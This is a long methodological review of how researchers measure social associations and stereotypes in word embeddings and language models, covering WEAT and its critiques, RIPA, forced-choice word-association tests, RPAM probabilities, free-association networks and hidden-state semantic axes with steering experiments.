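Word frequency also affects cosine similarity more directly. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved this in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* for idealised skip-gram and GloVe embeddings that reproduce their corpus's statistics exactly. In such a skip-gram embedding, the dot product of two vectors reflects how much more often the words occur together than chance predicts, while a vector's length depends on how common the word is. Suppose "door" is equally related to "he" and "she", so that both dot products are 2, and the vectors for "door", "he" and "she" have lengths 4, 5 and 4. The cosine is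 then 2/(4 × 5) = .10 with "he" and 2/(4 × 4) = .125 with "she", and "door" leans towards "she" only because "he" and "she" are not equally common.

Pairs such as "man" and "woman" are usually close enough in frequency to keep this error small, but lists of pleasant and unpleasant words may not be.

In their second proof, each list has only one word. The effect size *d* is then always 2 or -2, however small the difference, because the standard deviation of two numbers is half the gap between them. (With the sample standard deviation, it is always 1.41 or -1.41.) They show that "door" is rated more male than "curtain" when the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "man" and "woman", with a *p*-value of 0 both times. If the test counted the real split, *p* could not be below .5.

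This is a good reason to avoid very short lists, but it does not establish their broader conclusion that WEAT systematically overestimates associations. With longer lists, *d* is not automatically at its maximum, and the frequency error can raise or lower a score.

Their replacement, the relational inner product association (RIPA), does not divide by the length of the word's vector. For a single pair of attribute words *x* and *y*, the association of a word *w* is

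$$\beta(w)=\frac{w\cdot(x-y)}{|x-y|}$$

If there are several word pairs, the main direction shared by their differences replaces *x* - *y*. In an idealised skip-gram embedding, β is proportional to log[*p*(*w*|*x*)/*p*(*w*|*y*)], which compares how often *w* appears near *x* and near *y*. A researcher can estimate this log ratio directly from the corpus and compare it with β to see what training changed.

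In an embedding of Wikipedia, 200 neutral words were on average no more gendered than in the text. For 68 stereotyped words, the average strength of the gender association rose from .25 in the text to .45 in the embedding, and "nurse" went from -.19 to -1.05, where negative means female. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the increase to indirect similarity, in which words are close only because they appear near the same other words. An embedding can therefore exaggerate a stereotype relative to direct co-occurrence. It may not exaggerate what readers believe, since people may make the same indirect connections.

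RIPA has a firmer theoretical basis than cosine similarity, but when Joseph and Morgan compared it with the older formulas, it matched the surveys only slightly better.

### Taking the effect size apart

A single *d* does not show which of the two target lists is responsible for it. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, a multilevel version of the test, therefore report three things:

- **Level 1** is the usual *d*.
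- **Level 2** gives each target list its own effect size, based on whether that list is closer to one set of attribute words or the other.
- **Level 3** gives the four average cosines between target and attribute lists, with their standard deviations.

They reran the ten tests that Caliskan and colleagues had run on GloVe. Four of the results show why the extra levels matter:

| Target lists | Attribute lists | *d* | First target list's average cosines | Second target list's average cosines |
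|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments / weapons | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.53 | .11 / .05 | .12 / .16 |
| Young / old people's names | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.21 | .20 / .11 | .07 / .02 |
| European / African American names | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.40 | .12 / .09 | -.01 / .00 |
| Maths / arts words | male / female | 1.05 | .10 / .09 | .23 / .24 |

In the embeddings, words for weapons are closer to unpleasant words than to pleasant ones. Old people's names are closer to pleasant words, but less so than young people's names. African American names have almost no similarity to either list, which Wolfe and colleagues attribute to their rarity in the training text. For maths and arts, the effect size is above 1 even though the differences in similarity are only one-hundredth.

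At Level 2, only two of the ten tests, the ones about insects and weapons, showed each target list going with a different attribute, though people often read a high *d* that way. A non-significant result at Level 2 doesn't prove that an association is absent, however, because some attribute lists have only eight words.

The same breakdown changes the interpretation of a historical result. In embeddings of books by decade, *d* for maths, arts and gender fell to .07 around 1960 and rose to 1.25 in the 1990s, apparently returning to the level of the 1920s. But arts words leaned significantly female in the 1920s, while neither maths nor arts words leaned significantly either way in the 1990s.

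Level 3 also shows when cosine similarity has stopped working. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model, every average cosine was between .97 and .99, so all the word vectors pointed in almost the same direction. The values of *d* were inconsistent and mostly small. In the largest version, the averages ranged from .18 to .49, and *d* again resembled the results from static embeddings.

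### Testing the word lists

The accuracy of an axis depends on the word pairs that define it. Boutyline and Johnston (2023) compared ways of predicting that accuracy and found that a score they call PairDir consistently did best. PairDir measures how nearly parallel the differences between paired words are. The R package text2map implements the score, and its tutorial, *Juxtaposing “Anchor” Terms*, applies it to eight pairs for softness in the Google News embedding. The average is .17. Soft–hard scores .30 and delicate–dense scores -.004, which means that delicate–dense points in a direction unrelated to the others.

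To replace "delicate", Boutyline and Johnston tried each of about 100,000 words in its place, took the 100 with the highest scores and chose among them by hand. Choosing by hand was necessary because the score doesn't measure meaning. In the tutorial's test of 100 random words, "vomitous" scored highest.

PairDir measures consistency rather than accuracy. The three best pairs in the example are soft–hard, softest–hardest and softer–harder, which are naturally parallel because they are near-copies of each other. A low score may also reflect an awkward pairing. Re-pairing the words doesn't change the averaged axis, so it is worth trying "delicate" with "tough" before discarding "delicate". *Sociological Methodology* has since published another reliability score in *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces* (2026).

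Race axes need particular care. *Anchoring race* (2026) compared name lists in American, South African and general-purpose embeddings. An axis from sub-Saharan African to European names was the most stable and correlated best with human ratings, while American names carried over less well between embeddings. *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026) questions the assumption in any such axis that both ends are symmetrical and equally informative.

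Human ratings can also improve an axis directly. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (Erk and Apidianaki, 2024) combined word lists with people's ratings and predicted properties such as size, danger and formality much better than word lists alone, especially where the lists had done badly. This is risky for work on group perspectives, because ratings from the general public may shift the axis towards the public's view of the concept.

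### Small corpora

A rare word's vector depends on only a few sentences. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the error in the dot product of two words' vectors shrinks as the words co-occur more often. WEAT's *p*-value does not account for how often the words co-occur. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) examine how consistent gender-bias scores are across random seeds, scoring rules and word choices. Methods that factorise a table of co-occurrence counts can avoid random seeds, but they remain sensitive to the choice of texts.

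Van Loon and colleagues had a median of about 615,000 tweets per area, fewer than a good embedding usually needs. They worked around this as follows:

1. They trained a shared model on about a million tweets, with the same number from every area.
2. For each area, they continued training that model on 500,000 local tweets.
3. They ran WEAT on the updated model.
4. They repeated the whole procedure five times and averaged the scores.

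A word that rarely appears in an area's tweets stays close to its position in the shared model, which makes the area look more typical than it is.

### What an embedding cannot show

Even a perfectly stable embedding has only one vector per word for the whole corpus. If half of a community's writers praise trade unions and half condemn them, "union" may fall near the middle of an axis from bad to good, as it may if nobody has strong feelings. Consistent with this, Joseph and Morgan found lower accuracy for beliefs that people agree on less.

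An embedding averages over authors, giving more weight to prolific ones, so it can't show how many members of a group hold an association, or whether people who hold one association also tend to hold another. Training a separate embedding for each person would require several million words from each.

As in Nelson's narratives, the vectors also mix what a group's members write with what others write about them. In the Twitter study, van Loon and colleagues calculated bias scores from the tweets of everyone who tweeted in an area, but their survey averages for racial resentment and affirmative action covered only White respondents. They therefore compared White residents' attitudes with a score based partly on tweets in which Black residents mentioned their friends by name.

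Restricting the corpus to a group's own writing removes this problem but leaves a gap between what people publish and what they think. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster distinguish how a news article frames a subject from the meaning a reader takes away, which also depends on the reader's existing beliefs.

### Checks before trusting a result

1. Count every list word in every corpus. If two lists differ much in frequency, trim them until they match and rerun the test.
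2. Replace the target words with random neutral words of the same frequencies, a few hundred times. The real score should be well outside the range these produce.
3. Print the average cosines behind the score. If they are all close to 1, discard the result. If one target list is near 0 with everything, the corpus probably has too little about it.
4. Leave out each list word in turn, then repeat the test with a second list that someone else has drawn up. The direction of the result should not change.
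5. Retrain with new seeds and on resampled documents, and report the interval.
6. Ask members of the group to rate a few dozen words that span the whole scale, and correlate their ratings with the words' positions.
7. Read a sample of the passages that contain the target words, noting who wrote each one and whom it describes.

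## Measuring a language model's associations from its answers

Cosine similarity needs vectors, which the companies behind the most capable language models rarely release, but anyone can get a model's answers. Asking a model directly what it associates with what may not reveal its associations, because developers train models not to answer such questions with stereotypes. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on a standard set of ambiguous questions, such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one White, hadn't worked hard enough. The text didn't provide the answer, so "not enough info" was correct, and GPT-4 chose it 98% of the time.

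A model can score well on questions like these and still have the association, which it may produce only when it's less obvious what the question is testing. Researchers have therefore turned to indirect methods. The ones below measure a model's default associations, with no group assigned in the prompt.

### The LLM Word Association Test

Bai and colleagues took their word lists from Implicit Association Tests and replaced the timed responses with a choice:

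1. Pick two words or names that stand for two groups, such as "Julia" and "Ben".
2. Draw the same number of words from two opposed lists, such as wedding words and office words, and shuffle them together.
3. Tell the model to choose Julia or Ben for each word and to write the name after it.
4. Count the pairings and compute a score.
5. Repeat with other names, word orders and phrasings, and average the scores.

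The score is the share of wedding words the model paired with Julia, plus the share of office words it paired with Ben, minus 1. For example, shares of .8 and .9 give a score of .7. The score is 1 if every pairing fits the stereotype and -1 if every pairing reverses it. Favoring "Julia" equally on both lists doesn't raise the score, because a model that pairs Julia with 90% of each list scores .9 + .1 - 1 = 0.

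The formula printed in the paper is slightly different. It uses the share of *Julia's* words that are wedding words and the share of *Ben's* words that are office words. If Julia gets three of seven wedding words and Ben gets six of seven office words, the first method gives .29, as in the paper's worked example, and the printed formula gives .35. The two agree whenever each name gets half the words, but the printed formula divides by zero if a model gives every word to one name. Later studies have used both, so it helps to state which one was used.

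In one reply, GPT-4 assigned five of seven humanities subjects to "girl" and five of seven sciences to "boy", for a score of .43. In another, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", for a score of 1.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and early 2024 on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The average score differed significantly from 0 for 19 of them, but not for the two about Asian and Hispanic names. The associations were strongest for race, followed by gender, health and religion. For sexual orientation, the models leaned in favour of gay people. Larger models tended to score higher.

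Later work also found a gap between direct and indirect questions. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026) had seven models assign positive and negative words to "transgender" or "cisgender", in English and Spanish. The models disproportionately assigned negative words to "transgender" in most of the eight topics tested, including appearance, risk and veracity. They showed no bias when asked directly.

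### How the wording changes the score

The result for "black" and "white" is the most dramatic of these, but also the least secure. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) repeated the test on models that developers had trained to avoid offensive output, and the models paired "black" with the negative words 91.4% of the time. The figure was similar, at 93.6%, when the words were explicitly marked as colours, but fell to 38.5% with racial names, below the 50% expected from random pairing. The models were apparently treating "black" and "white" as colours, and black has many gloomy associations unrelated to people. Bai and colleagues did find racial associations with names, but their scores were lower for African names than for the word "black". Their evidence of racial associations is therefore weaker than the result for "black" and "white" suggests.

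Labels can also raise a score. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, studied Straattaal, an urban variety of Dutch that borrows words from Sranan, Papiamento, English and Moroccan heritage languages. Seven models matched 75 Straattaal words, such as "doekoe" (money), and their standard Dutch equivalents to names such as Mohamed and Martijn. Stating in the prompt which words were Straattaal and which names suggested a migration background raised the average score by .36. Average scores differed even more between models, from .05 for Qwen3-30B to .87 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

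### Reasoning before answering

Many models can now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, reran the test on the fifteen stereotypes that had given consistent results, with and without this step:

| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
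| Claude Opus 4.1 | .59 | .18 |
| GPT-4.1 (without), o3 (with) | .41 | .13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .52 | .49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .46 | .46 |

The Claude and Gemini rows are the most direct comparisons, because each compares the same model with its reasoning setting on and off. The GPT row compares two different models, and for Llama, "reasoning" was only an instruction to think step by step.

In a second experiment, Apsel and Jones examined whether reasoning weakens a model's associations or only stops the model from expressing them. They repeated the test with words that carry no social stereotype but tend to appear near positive or negative words. "Restore" tends to appear near words like "peace" and "health", and "cause" near words like "damage" and "illness", although people rate both as neutral. The models paired such words with pleasant and unpleasant terms accordingly, and reasoning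 made no significant difference for any model. If reasoning generally reduced the influence of word statistics, these scores should have dropped too. It is more likely that reasoning gives the values from a model's training more chance to shape the answer on topics where developers have taught it to be careful. Apsel and Jones favour this explanation but could not test it. The second experiment also used only eight target words, so it could have missed a modest effect.

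A low score, such as Claude Opus 4.1's .18 with reasoning switched on, may accurately describe how the model answers but be a poor measure of what it learned from its training texts.

### Refusals

The models Bai and colleagues tested never refused to pair words, but they refused to make about 20% of a related set of decisions, most often those about guilt and weapons. Leaving refusals out of the average removes the cases in which safety training had the most effect, while counting them as unbiased hides the difference between refusing and answering without bias.

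In *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, Cohen and Kincaid (2026) use one statistical model to estimate the probability that a language model gives a usable answer, and a second to compare the accuracy of the usable answers under two sets of labels. In the congruent condition, the language model sorts a word such as "salary" into "male + career" or "female + family". In the incongruent condition, the options are "female + career" and "male + family". "Salary" belongs with career in both conditions, so an association between men and careers can only show up as extra mistakes in the incongruent condition.

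More than 98% of answers were usable throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 was 8.6 percentage points less accurate with the incongruent career labels, or roughly seven more mistakes in 80 trials. The gap was 1.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for GPT-5, the latter indistinguishable from zero. Cohen and Kincaid suggest that training can greatly reduce such interference. But every item here has a right answer, and a model that follows sorting rules well will get it right regardless of what it associates with men. People take the equivalent test under time pressure, which lets the association interfere. GPT-5's near-perfect accuracy is therefore weak evidence about its associations, and Cohen and Kincaid themselves decline to interpret it as neutrality.

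### Reading probabilities instead of choices

A written answer doesn't show how close the choice was. If a model assigns a probability of 51% to "Ben" after "office" and 49% to "Julia", it will write "Ben" every time when set to pick the most likely word. It is therefore better to use the probabilities when they are available.

The Relative Probability Association Metric does this. Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, put a target word into a bland template, "These words are associated: man and", and read off the score *z* that the model gives each attribute word as the next word. They then turn these scores into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function over the attribute words alone:

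$$p(v,t)=\frac{e^{z(v,t)}}{\sum_{u\in C}e^{z(u,t)}}$$

Here *t* is the target, *v* an attribute word and *C* the full set of attribute words. Suppose the scores after "man" are 2 for "math", 1 for "algebra", 1 for "poetry" and 0 for "art". The shares are then .53, .20, .20 and .07. The association of "man" with maths rather than arts is the average share of the maths words minus the average share of the arts words, or about .23. To compare two groups of targets, Hodel and colleagues use these differences in WEAT's effect size instead of differences in cosine similarity.

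On GPT-2, the softmax step raised the correlation between the metric's pleasantness scores and people's ratings from -.37 to .79 with one template and from .02 to .85 with another. Some targets make every attribute word unlikely to come next, for reasons of grammar or topic, and dividing by their total probability cancels this out. It does not cancel differences among the attribute words themselves, so a word common enough to take most of the total after any target will dominate the result. It is worth printing each word's share to check for this.

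Hodel and colleagues used RPAM to test GPT-2, Mistral-7B and the chat version, Mistral-7B-Instruct. In all three models, it found the ten associations from the original WEAT study, in the expected direction. This is an improvement on earlier methods, which had missed some of them on GPT-2. However, all ten are associations that people are known to hold, so the results show that RPAM detects real associations but not how often it would report one that doesn't exist.

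RPAM was also checked against what the models write. Mistral-7B-Instruct rated the pleasantness of 398 words from 1 to 5, and its ratings correlated at .73 with the RPAM scores. The model's ratings agreed more closely with people's ratings (.89) than the RPAM scores did (about .70). For everyday words, asking the model directly therefore gives a better estimate of human judgement. RPAM should be more useful where asking fails, either because the topic is sensitive or because the model can't follow instructions. However, there is the least evidence for RPAM in those cases, because the comparisons with generated text used mostly non-social words and movie reviews.

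The scores here also depend on the template. For combinations of five words, Mistral-7B-Instruct's scores correlated with human ratings at .77 with one template and .44 with the other. Hodel and colleagues developed both templates by testing variants on GPT-2 with the same human data they later used to evaluate it, so the GPT-2 figures are probably slightly too high. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Mistral-7B from 2023. RPAM requires next-word probabilities, so researchers can't use it on closed models that don't provide them.

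### Free associations from models and people

Both methods require the researcher to choose the options in advance. In a free-association task, the participant instead gets a cue word and responds with the first words that come to mind. People and models can do the same task, so people's responses can also serve as a benchmark.

Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, used an existing collection in which people gave three responses to each of about 12,000 cues, with 100 repetitions per cue. A matching collection contains responses from Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku. They built one network for people and one for each model:

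1. Link each cue to its responses, with a stronger link for a more frequent response, and delete links that occurred only once.
2. Place a quantity of "activation" on a starting word such as "woman".
3. Let every active word keep half its activation and pass the rest to its neighbours in proportion to the strength of the links. Repeat this for a fixed number of steps.
4. Correct for the fact that well-connected words collect more activation from everywhere.
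5. Compare how much reaches "compassionate" from "woman" and from "man".

The procedure has some psychological support, because in earlier work the activation that reached a word predicted how fast people recognised that word after seeing the starting word. The procedure also includes indirect links, so it measures some of the relational structure among thousands of concepts, which a list of forced pairings can't do.

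People's associations were more gender-stereotyped than those of any of the three models. "African" had relatively negative associations in all four networks, people's and the three models'. On other topics, the models were sometimes more stereotyped than people and sometimes less. "Muslim" leaned negative for people and positive for the models, perhaps because developers had trained the models to avoid the stereotype. The models' associations differed among categories of sexual orientation, while people's were almost the same for each category.

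The results on political parties are much less reliable. People's network linked anger, disgust, fear and sadness more strongly to "republican" than to "democrat", while Llama 3's linked them more strongly to "democrat". But these results depend on the method used for the correction in step 4. With one common method, people's network linked all eight emotions, including both joy and sadness, more strongly to Republicans. Abramski and colleagues chose the other method because its results fitted a theory in which opposite emotions should attach to opposite parties. That is a poor reason to prefer a measurement, since it assumes part of the answer. The gender, religion and ethnicity results followed the same pattern with both methods.

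Some of the differences between people and models may come from how varied the answers were. A hundred people's answers reflect a hundred different lives, while a hundred answers from one model are repeated draws from the same probabilities. Haiku's network had about 65,000 links, compared with 317,000 in the human network. The human sample was mostly native English speakers, largely American and British, so it is a benchmark for that group rather than for people in general.

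### Does a forced choice reveal a stored association?

A model told to sort office words and wedding words between Ben and Julia needs some rule for doing so, and the gender stereotype is the most obvious one. A high score might show only that the model recognised this rule, in which case the test measures how it handles a sorting task.

The best evidence for this objection is that people who take the test can be as extreme as GPT-4. Oldenhof and colleagues gave 40 Dutch speakers the pairing task with a shorter word list. The participants' average score was .84, and in 100 of 160 completed tests every pairing was stereotypical. Naming the categories made no difference, presumably because people had already spotted them. Bai and colleagues had described GPT-4's all-or-nothing pairings as more extreme than human associations, but they had no human scores on the same test.

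A model also writes its list one word at a time, so its earlier pairings can influence later ones. If it has a 60% chance of making the first pairing stereotypical and then follows the same pattern throughout, it will score 1 in 60% of runs and -1 in the rest. The average, .2, is the same as if it had made each choice independently with those odds, so averaging over many runs still gives the right answer, but a single extreme score isn't evidence of a strong association. Asking about each word in a separate conversation prevents one pairing from influencing the next.

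Defenders of the test reply that its scores predict other behaviour. Bai and colleagues wrote decision tasks to match each stereotype. In one, GPT-4 described a Black and a White preschooler entering a drawing competition, then suggested which child should draw "painful" and which "joyful". Across such tasks, an increase of 1 in the association score multiplied the odds of a decision against the marginalised group by 2.68, which would raise a 50% probability at a score of 0 to 73% at a score of 1. Association scores predicted decisions better than cosine similarities from OpenAI's separate embedding models.

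The link is real, but the design inflates it. GPT-4 paired the words and made the decision in the same prompt, so its pairings were already in the context when it decided, and the decisions reused the same kinds of words. Some of the correlation may just be consistency within one conversation. More convincing evidence would come from running the two tasks separately and testing whether stereotypes with higher scores also produce more biased decisions.

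Hirsch and colleagues used a separate task, in which models gave a medical appointment to one of two patients. Most models favoured cisgender patients for gynaecology and breast care, while the OpenAI and Gemini models favoured transgender patients for HIV tests and mental health. A general score for negative associations could not have predicted both preferences. To predict such decisions, a researcher needs to measure associations between a group and a particular kind of care. The preferences shrank when the task included the patients' symptoms.

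RPAM's correlation of .73 supports only the conclusion that two ways of extracting a word's pleasantness from one model largely agree. Such agreement is still the best answer to the objection that a pattern is a product of the task, because a pattern that appears in forced pairings, next-word probabilities and free associations is unlikely to come from any one of them. Answers alone don't show whether the pattern also exists in the model's hidden states.

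### What "implicit" means for a model

Much of this literature calls the results "implicit bias", a term that covers at least two claims. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) describes implicit bias as subtle, unconscious and automatic, and extends the idea from people to models. Bai and colleagues mean only that they measured the association indirectly, and state that this implies nothing about conscious or unconscious states. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) similarly uses association scores to diagnose errors in content moderation without assuming any subconscious process.

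The stronger reading has little support. Oldenhof and colleagues point out that the pairing task is indirect but not implicit even for people, who have time to think and apparently sort by category on purpose. Models can also sometimes detect these associations in their own answers. GPT-4 mostly failed to flag its biased answers when Bai and colleagues had it check them, but in *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT immediately identified the bias in its pairings when asked how it might be mistaken.

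Oldenhof and colleagues also compared indirect and direct measures. Among people, scores on a timed Implicit Association Test barely correlated with explicit ratings of who speaks Straattaal (.19). Among models, pairing scores and ratings correlated at .58 even when the prompt didn't name the categories. They suggest that a model has no separate automatic process, so both tasks draw on the same learned associations. The idea is plausible, but the two correlations aren't comparable, because the first is across individual people and the second is across combinations of model and instruction. An instruction to answer as a Straattaal speaker lowered both the pairing scores and the ratings, which would produce a correlation by itself.

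"Indirectly measured association" is clumsier than "implicit bias" but accurate. A usable report of such an association also gives the model version, the exact words and template, the reasoning setting and the number of refusals. Changing any of the first three can change the score by more than the differences between stereotypes that researchers usually want to interpret.

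## Measuring associations in a model's hidden states

A model's answers can reflect its safety training or a rule it picked up from the task, as well as its associations. Its hidden states offer a second way to measure those associations. Because hidden states are vectors, researchers can reuse the axes and cosine measures developed for static embeddings. This method requires a model with public weights, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen.

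*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, by Kozlowski and Boutyline, is the fullest test of this approach. It compares four such models with the survey of 360 words described earlier.

### From prompts to axes

The procedure has five steps:

1. Write a few neutral prompts with a gap for the word. Kozlowski and Boutyline used four. For "piano", these ask the model to talk about pianos, to give its associations with the word, to describe what comes to mind on hearing it, and to define it. The last prompt also supplies the start of the reply, "The word piano means".
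2. Run each prompt through the model and record the hidden states at one layer. In Llama 3.2 3B, this gives 3,072 numbers per token.
3. Average the vectors of all the tokens in each prompt, then average the results across the four prompts. This gives one vector for "piano".
4. For each semantic axis, choose ten pairs of antonyms, such as good–bad and great–terrible. Compute a vector for each antonym in the same way, then average the ten differences, as with static embeddings.
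5. Take the cosine between each word's vector and each axis, and between each pair of axes.

This method involves no training, so there are no random seeds to vary. The result can still depend on the prompts and antonyms, so a researcher should repeat the measurement with different ones. PairDir, the check in text2map for whether antonym pairs point the same way, also works here because it only needs vectors.

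### Choosing the context

*Everyone Was Right* (2026) estimates that 56% to 72% of the variation among token vectors is specific to the context in which a word appears. Averaging over contexts reduces this share. If context accounts for 64% of the variation and the word for 36%, averaging over four unrelated contexts raises the word's share to .36/(.36 + .64/4), or 69%. Averaging over 50 raises it to 97%.

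More contexts don't always give a better measurement, though. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 5,000 common nouns in eight models. They compared vectors averaged over 50 web sentences with vectors from a single prompt, such as a question about the word's meaning. They then measured how closely the similarities between words in each model matched those in the other seven. The correlation was .57 with the web sentences and about .8 with the single prompts. They suggest that the sentences mix a word's different senses with the sentences' other content. A shared prompt also affects every word similarly, and subtracting the average vector removes that shared effect.

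Neutral prompts are better for measuring a word's general meaning, while sentences from a particular field or community are more suitable for studying how the model represents the word in that context.

### Choosing the token

Models often split a word into several tokens. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* gives the example of "corkscrew", which Llama 3.1 divides into "c", "orks" and "crew". The vector for "crew" contains information from the two earlier tokens at later layers but not at layer 0, so using the last token at layer 0 would measure "crew" instead of "corkscrew".

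Kozlowski and Boutyline got consistent results whether they averaged hidden states over all tokens or used only the last token of the prompt. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee compared the same two methods when measuring how axes differ between political personas. The differences found by the two methods correlated at .95, but were about half as large with averaging. The sizes of such differences are therefore comparable only between measurements that handle tokens the same way.

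### Choosing the layer

The first layers stay close to individual tokens, and the last ones are increasingly devoted to predicting the next token. Most researchers therefore use layers in between, but the best depth varies:

- Kozlowski and Boutyline used a layer 30% of the way through the 3B model and one halfway through the 70B model.
- Schiekiera and colleagues compared hidden states with the models' own word choices. The match was closest at about 30% depth with single prompts and 72% with averaged web sentences.
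- Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee found that the effects of a persona appeared only from about halfway, and used a layer at 75%.

A poor choice of layer can reverse a result. Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues (2024), in *Profiling Bias in LLMs*, measured how twelve models associated male and female names with warmth and competence. All twelve associated female names more with warmth, and most associated male names more with competence, as people do. The associations were fairly consistent across layers, but in some models they reversed in the first or last layers.

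Researchers overstate the match between a model's hidden states and human ratings if they use the same ratings to choose the best layer and to report how well it matches. They can avoid this by choosing the layer on one set of words and testing it on another, or by reporting results for every layer.

### Correcting the cosines

*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that one to five unusually large dimensions often dominated cosine similarity in the language models it tested, though these dimensions mattered much less for the models' behaviour. Suppose two vectors of 4,096 numbers both have a value of 100 in one position and unrelated values of about 1 or -1 everywhere else. Their cosine is roughly 10,000/(10,000 + 4,095), or .71, almost entirely because of that one position. *Everyone Was Right* deals with this by dividing each dimension by its standard deviation.

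Hidden states also tend to share a common direction, which makes all words look similar. Schiekiera and colleagues therefore subtract the average vector of the vocabulary before computing cosines. Without this step, zero on an axis is not a meaningful midpoint. Schuster and colleagues used the sign of a word's position to predict whether it described high or low competence. For GPT-Neo-125M, a small early model, the predictions were only 33% accurate. Accuracy rose to 71% when they used the average position as the cut-off instead, because the axis had ordered the words reasonably well but zero was the wrong cut-off.

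### Agreement with human ratings

The survey repeats a 1958 study that rated the same words on 20 scales, and adds newer scales for social attributes. On each of the 32 scales, Kozlowski and Boutyline correlated the words' average ratings with their positions on the corresponding axis in the model. The correlations ranged from above .3 to above .8. Llama 3.2 3B did slightly better than Llama 3.1 70B, so a larger model isn't necessarily better for measuring these associations. Two Qwen3 models gave similar results.

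These are strong results for a method that doesn't prompt the model for ratings. However, the words chosen for the 1958 study varied widely on psychological scales. Correlations are higher when ratings are more spread out, as the results for race and gender in static embeddings showed. A list of political terms that people rate similarly would probably give lower correlations.

Kozlowski and Boutyline then tested whether the 32 scales relate to one another in the model as they do in the survey. They compared the correlations between survey ratings for all 496 pairs of scales with two measures from the model: the correlation between words' positions on the two axes, and the cosine between the axes. Both measures closely reproduced the survey's pattern. The cosine is the stricter test because it doesn't depend on which 360 words are in the survey.

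People's ratings on many scales largely reduce to three dimensions, which psychologists call evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Kozlowski and Boutyline looked for similar dimensions in the models using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scales that account for the most variation. The first three components accounted for more than 70% of the variation in words' positions. They accounted for more than 45% of the variation in the axis vectors themselves in the 3B model and 33% in the 70B model. If the axes were all at right angles, three components would account for 3/32 of that variation, or about 9%.

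The models' three-dimensional space also closely matched the survey's, but only after rotation. Before rotation, the first component was good–bad in both, but the second and third matched less well. The models and the survey therefore share a space, but not necessarily separate dimensions for potency and activity. Canonical correlation analysis, the method used here, finds the best-matching combinations of dimensions, so it produces some correlation even in unrelated data. With three dimensions and 32 scales, chance alone would give correlations of around √(3/31), or .31. The reported correlations were high on all three dimensions, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

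A more serious concern is that good–bad runs through so many of the scales. A model that distinguished only pleasant words from unpleasant ones would already reproduce many of the 496 correlations. To test for more than this, a researcher can remove the good–bad direction from every other axis before computing the cosines:

$$a' = a - (a\cdot\hat g)\,\hat g$$

Here *a* is an axis and *ĝ* is the good–bad axis scaled to length 1. The survey correlations must also control for each word's good–bad rating. If the model's and survey's patterns still agree, the model has captured relations beyond general approval.

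Other kinds of human judgement match hidden states less well. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) found only modest correlations, for most models, between people's ratings of how typical an item is of its category and how close the item lies to the category's centre in the model. An axis is a single direction that the researcher defines with antonyms, whereas distance from a centre combines all the ways an item differs from that centre. So evidence that axes work doesn't show that all distances in the space match human judgement.

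### The spillover test

Axes could match human ratings without having any effect on what the model writes. Kozlowski and Boutyline tested this with activation steering:

1. They asked the model whether it associates a word, such as "piano", more with "soft" or "hard", and recorded the probability of each answer.
2. They added a different axis, such as beautiful–ugly, to the hidden states of the tokens for "piano", and recorded the probabilities again.
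3. They repeated this for every word and every pair of axes, pushing in both directions.

They changed only the tokens for the word, so the push could affect the answer only by altering how the model represented "piano". The change to the hidden state *w* was

$$w' = w + \alpha\,|w|\,\hat f$$

where *f̂* is the added axis scaled to length 1 and α is .33. If the cosine between this axis and soft–hard is .4, the word also moves along soft–hard by .33 × .4, or 13% of the length of *w*.

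That follows from geometry alone, so the experiment tested whether the model's answers would change too. The higher the cosine between two axes, the more a push along one changed the word's rating on the other. This is evidence that the model uses directions close to these axes when it judges words. It isn't evidence that the axes match human associations, since a model with very strange associations could produce the same result.

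Spillover was much smaller in the 70B model than in the 3B model, but pushing a word along an axis also changed that axis's own rating only about a tenth as much. The smaller spillover therefore doesn't mean that the 70B model's axes are more independent. Steering had less effect on the larger model overall, so a weak steering effect is poor evidence that an association is absent.

### Input token embeddings

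A large model's input layer stores one fixed vector per token, which makes it the closest thing in the model to a static embedding. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) measured associations in this layer, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 models. It used the same survey but dropped 59 words that the models split into several tokens.

| | Input embeddings (2025) | Hidden states (2026) |
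|---|---|---|
| Words and scales | 301 and 28 | 360 and 32 |
| Correlation with ratings, by scale | about .3 to .7 | above .3 to above .8 |
| Variation in word positions captured by three components | 40% to 55% | more than 70% |
| Can a prompt change the vectors? | No | Yes |

The hidden states appear to match people better, although the two studies used different models, words and scales. Both studies used the same survey, so they don't independently confirm each other.

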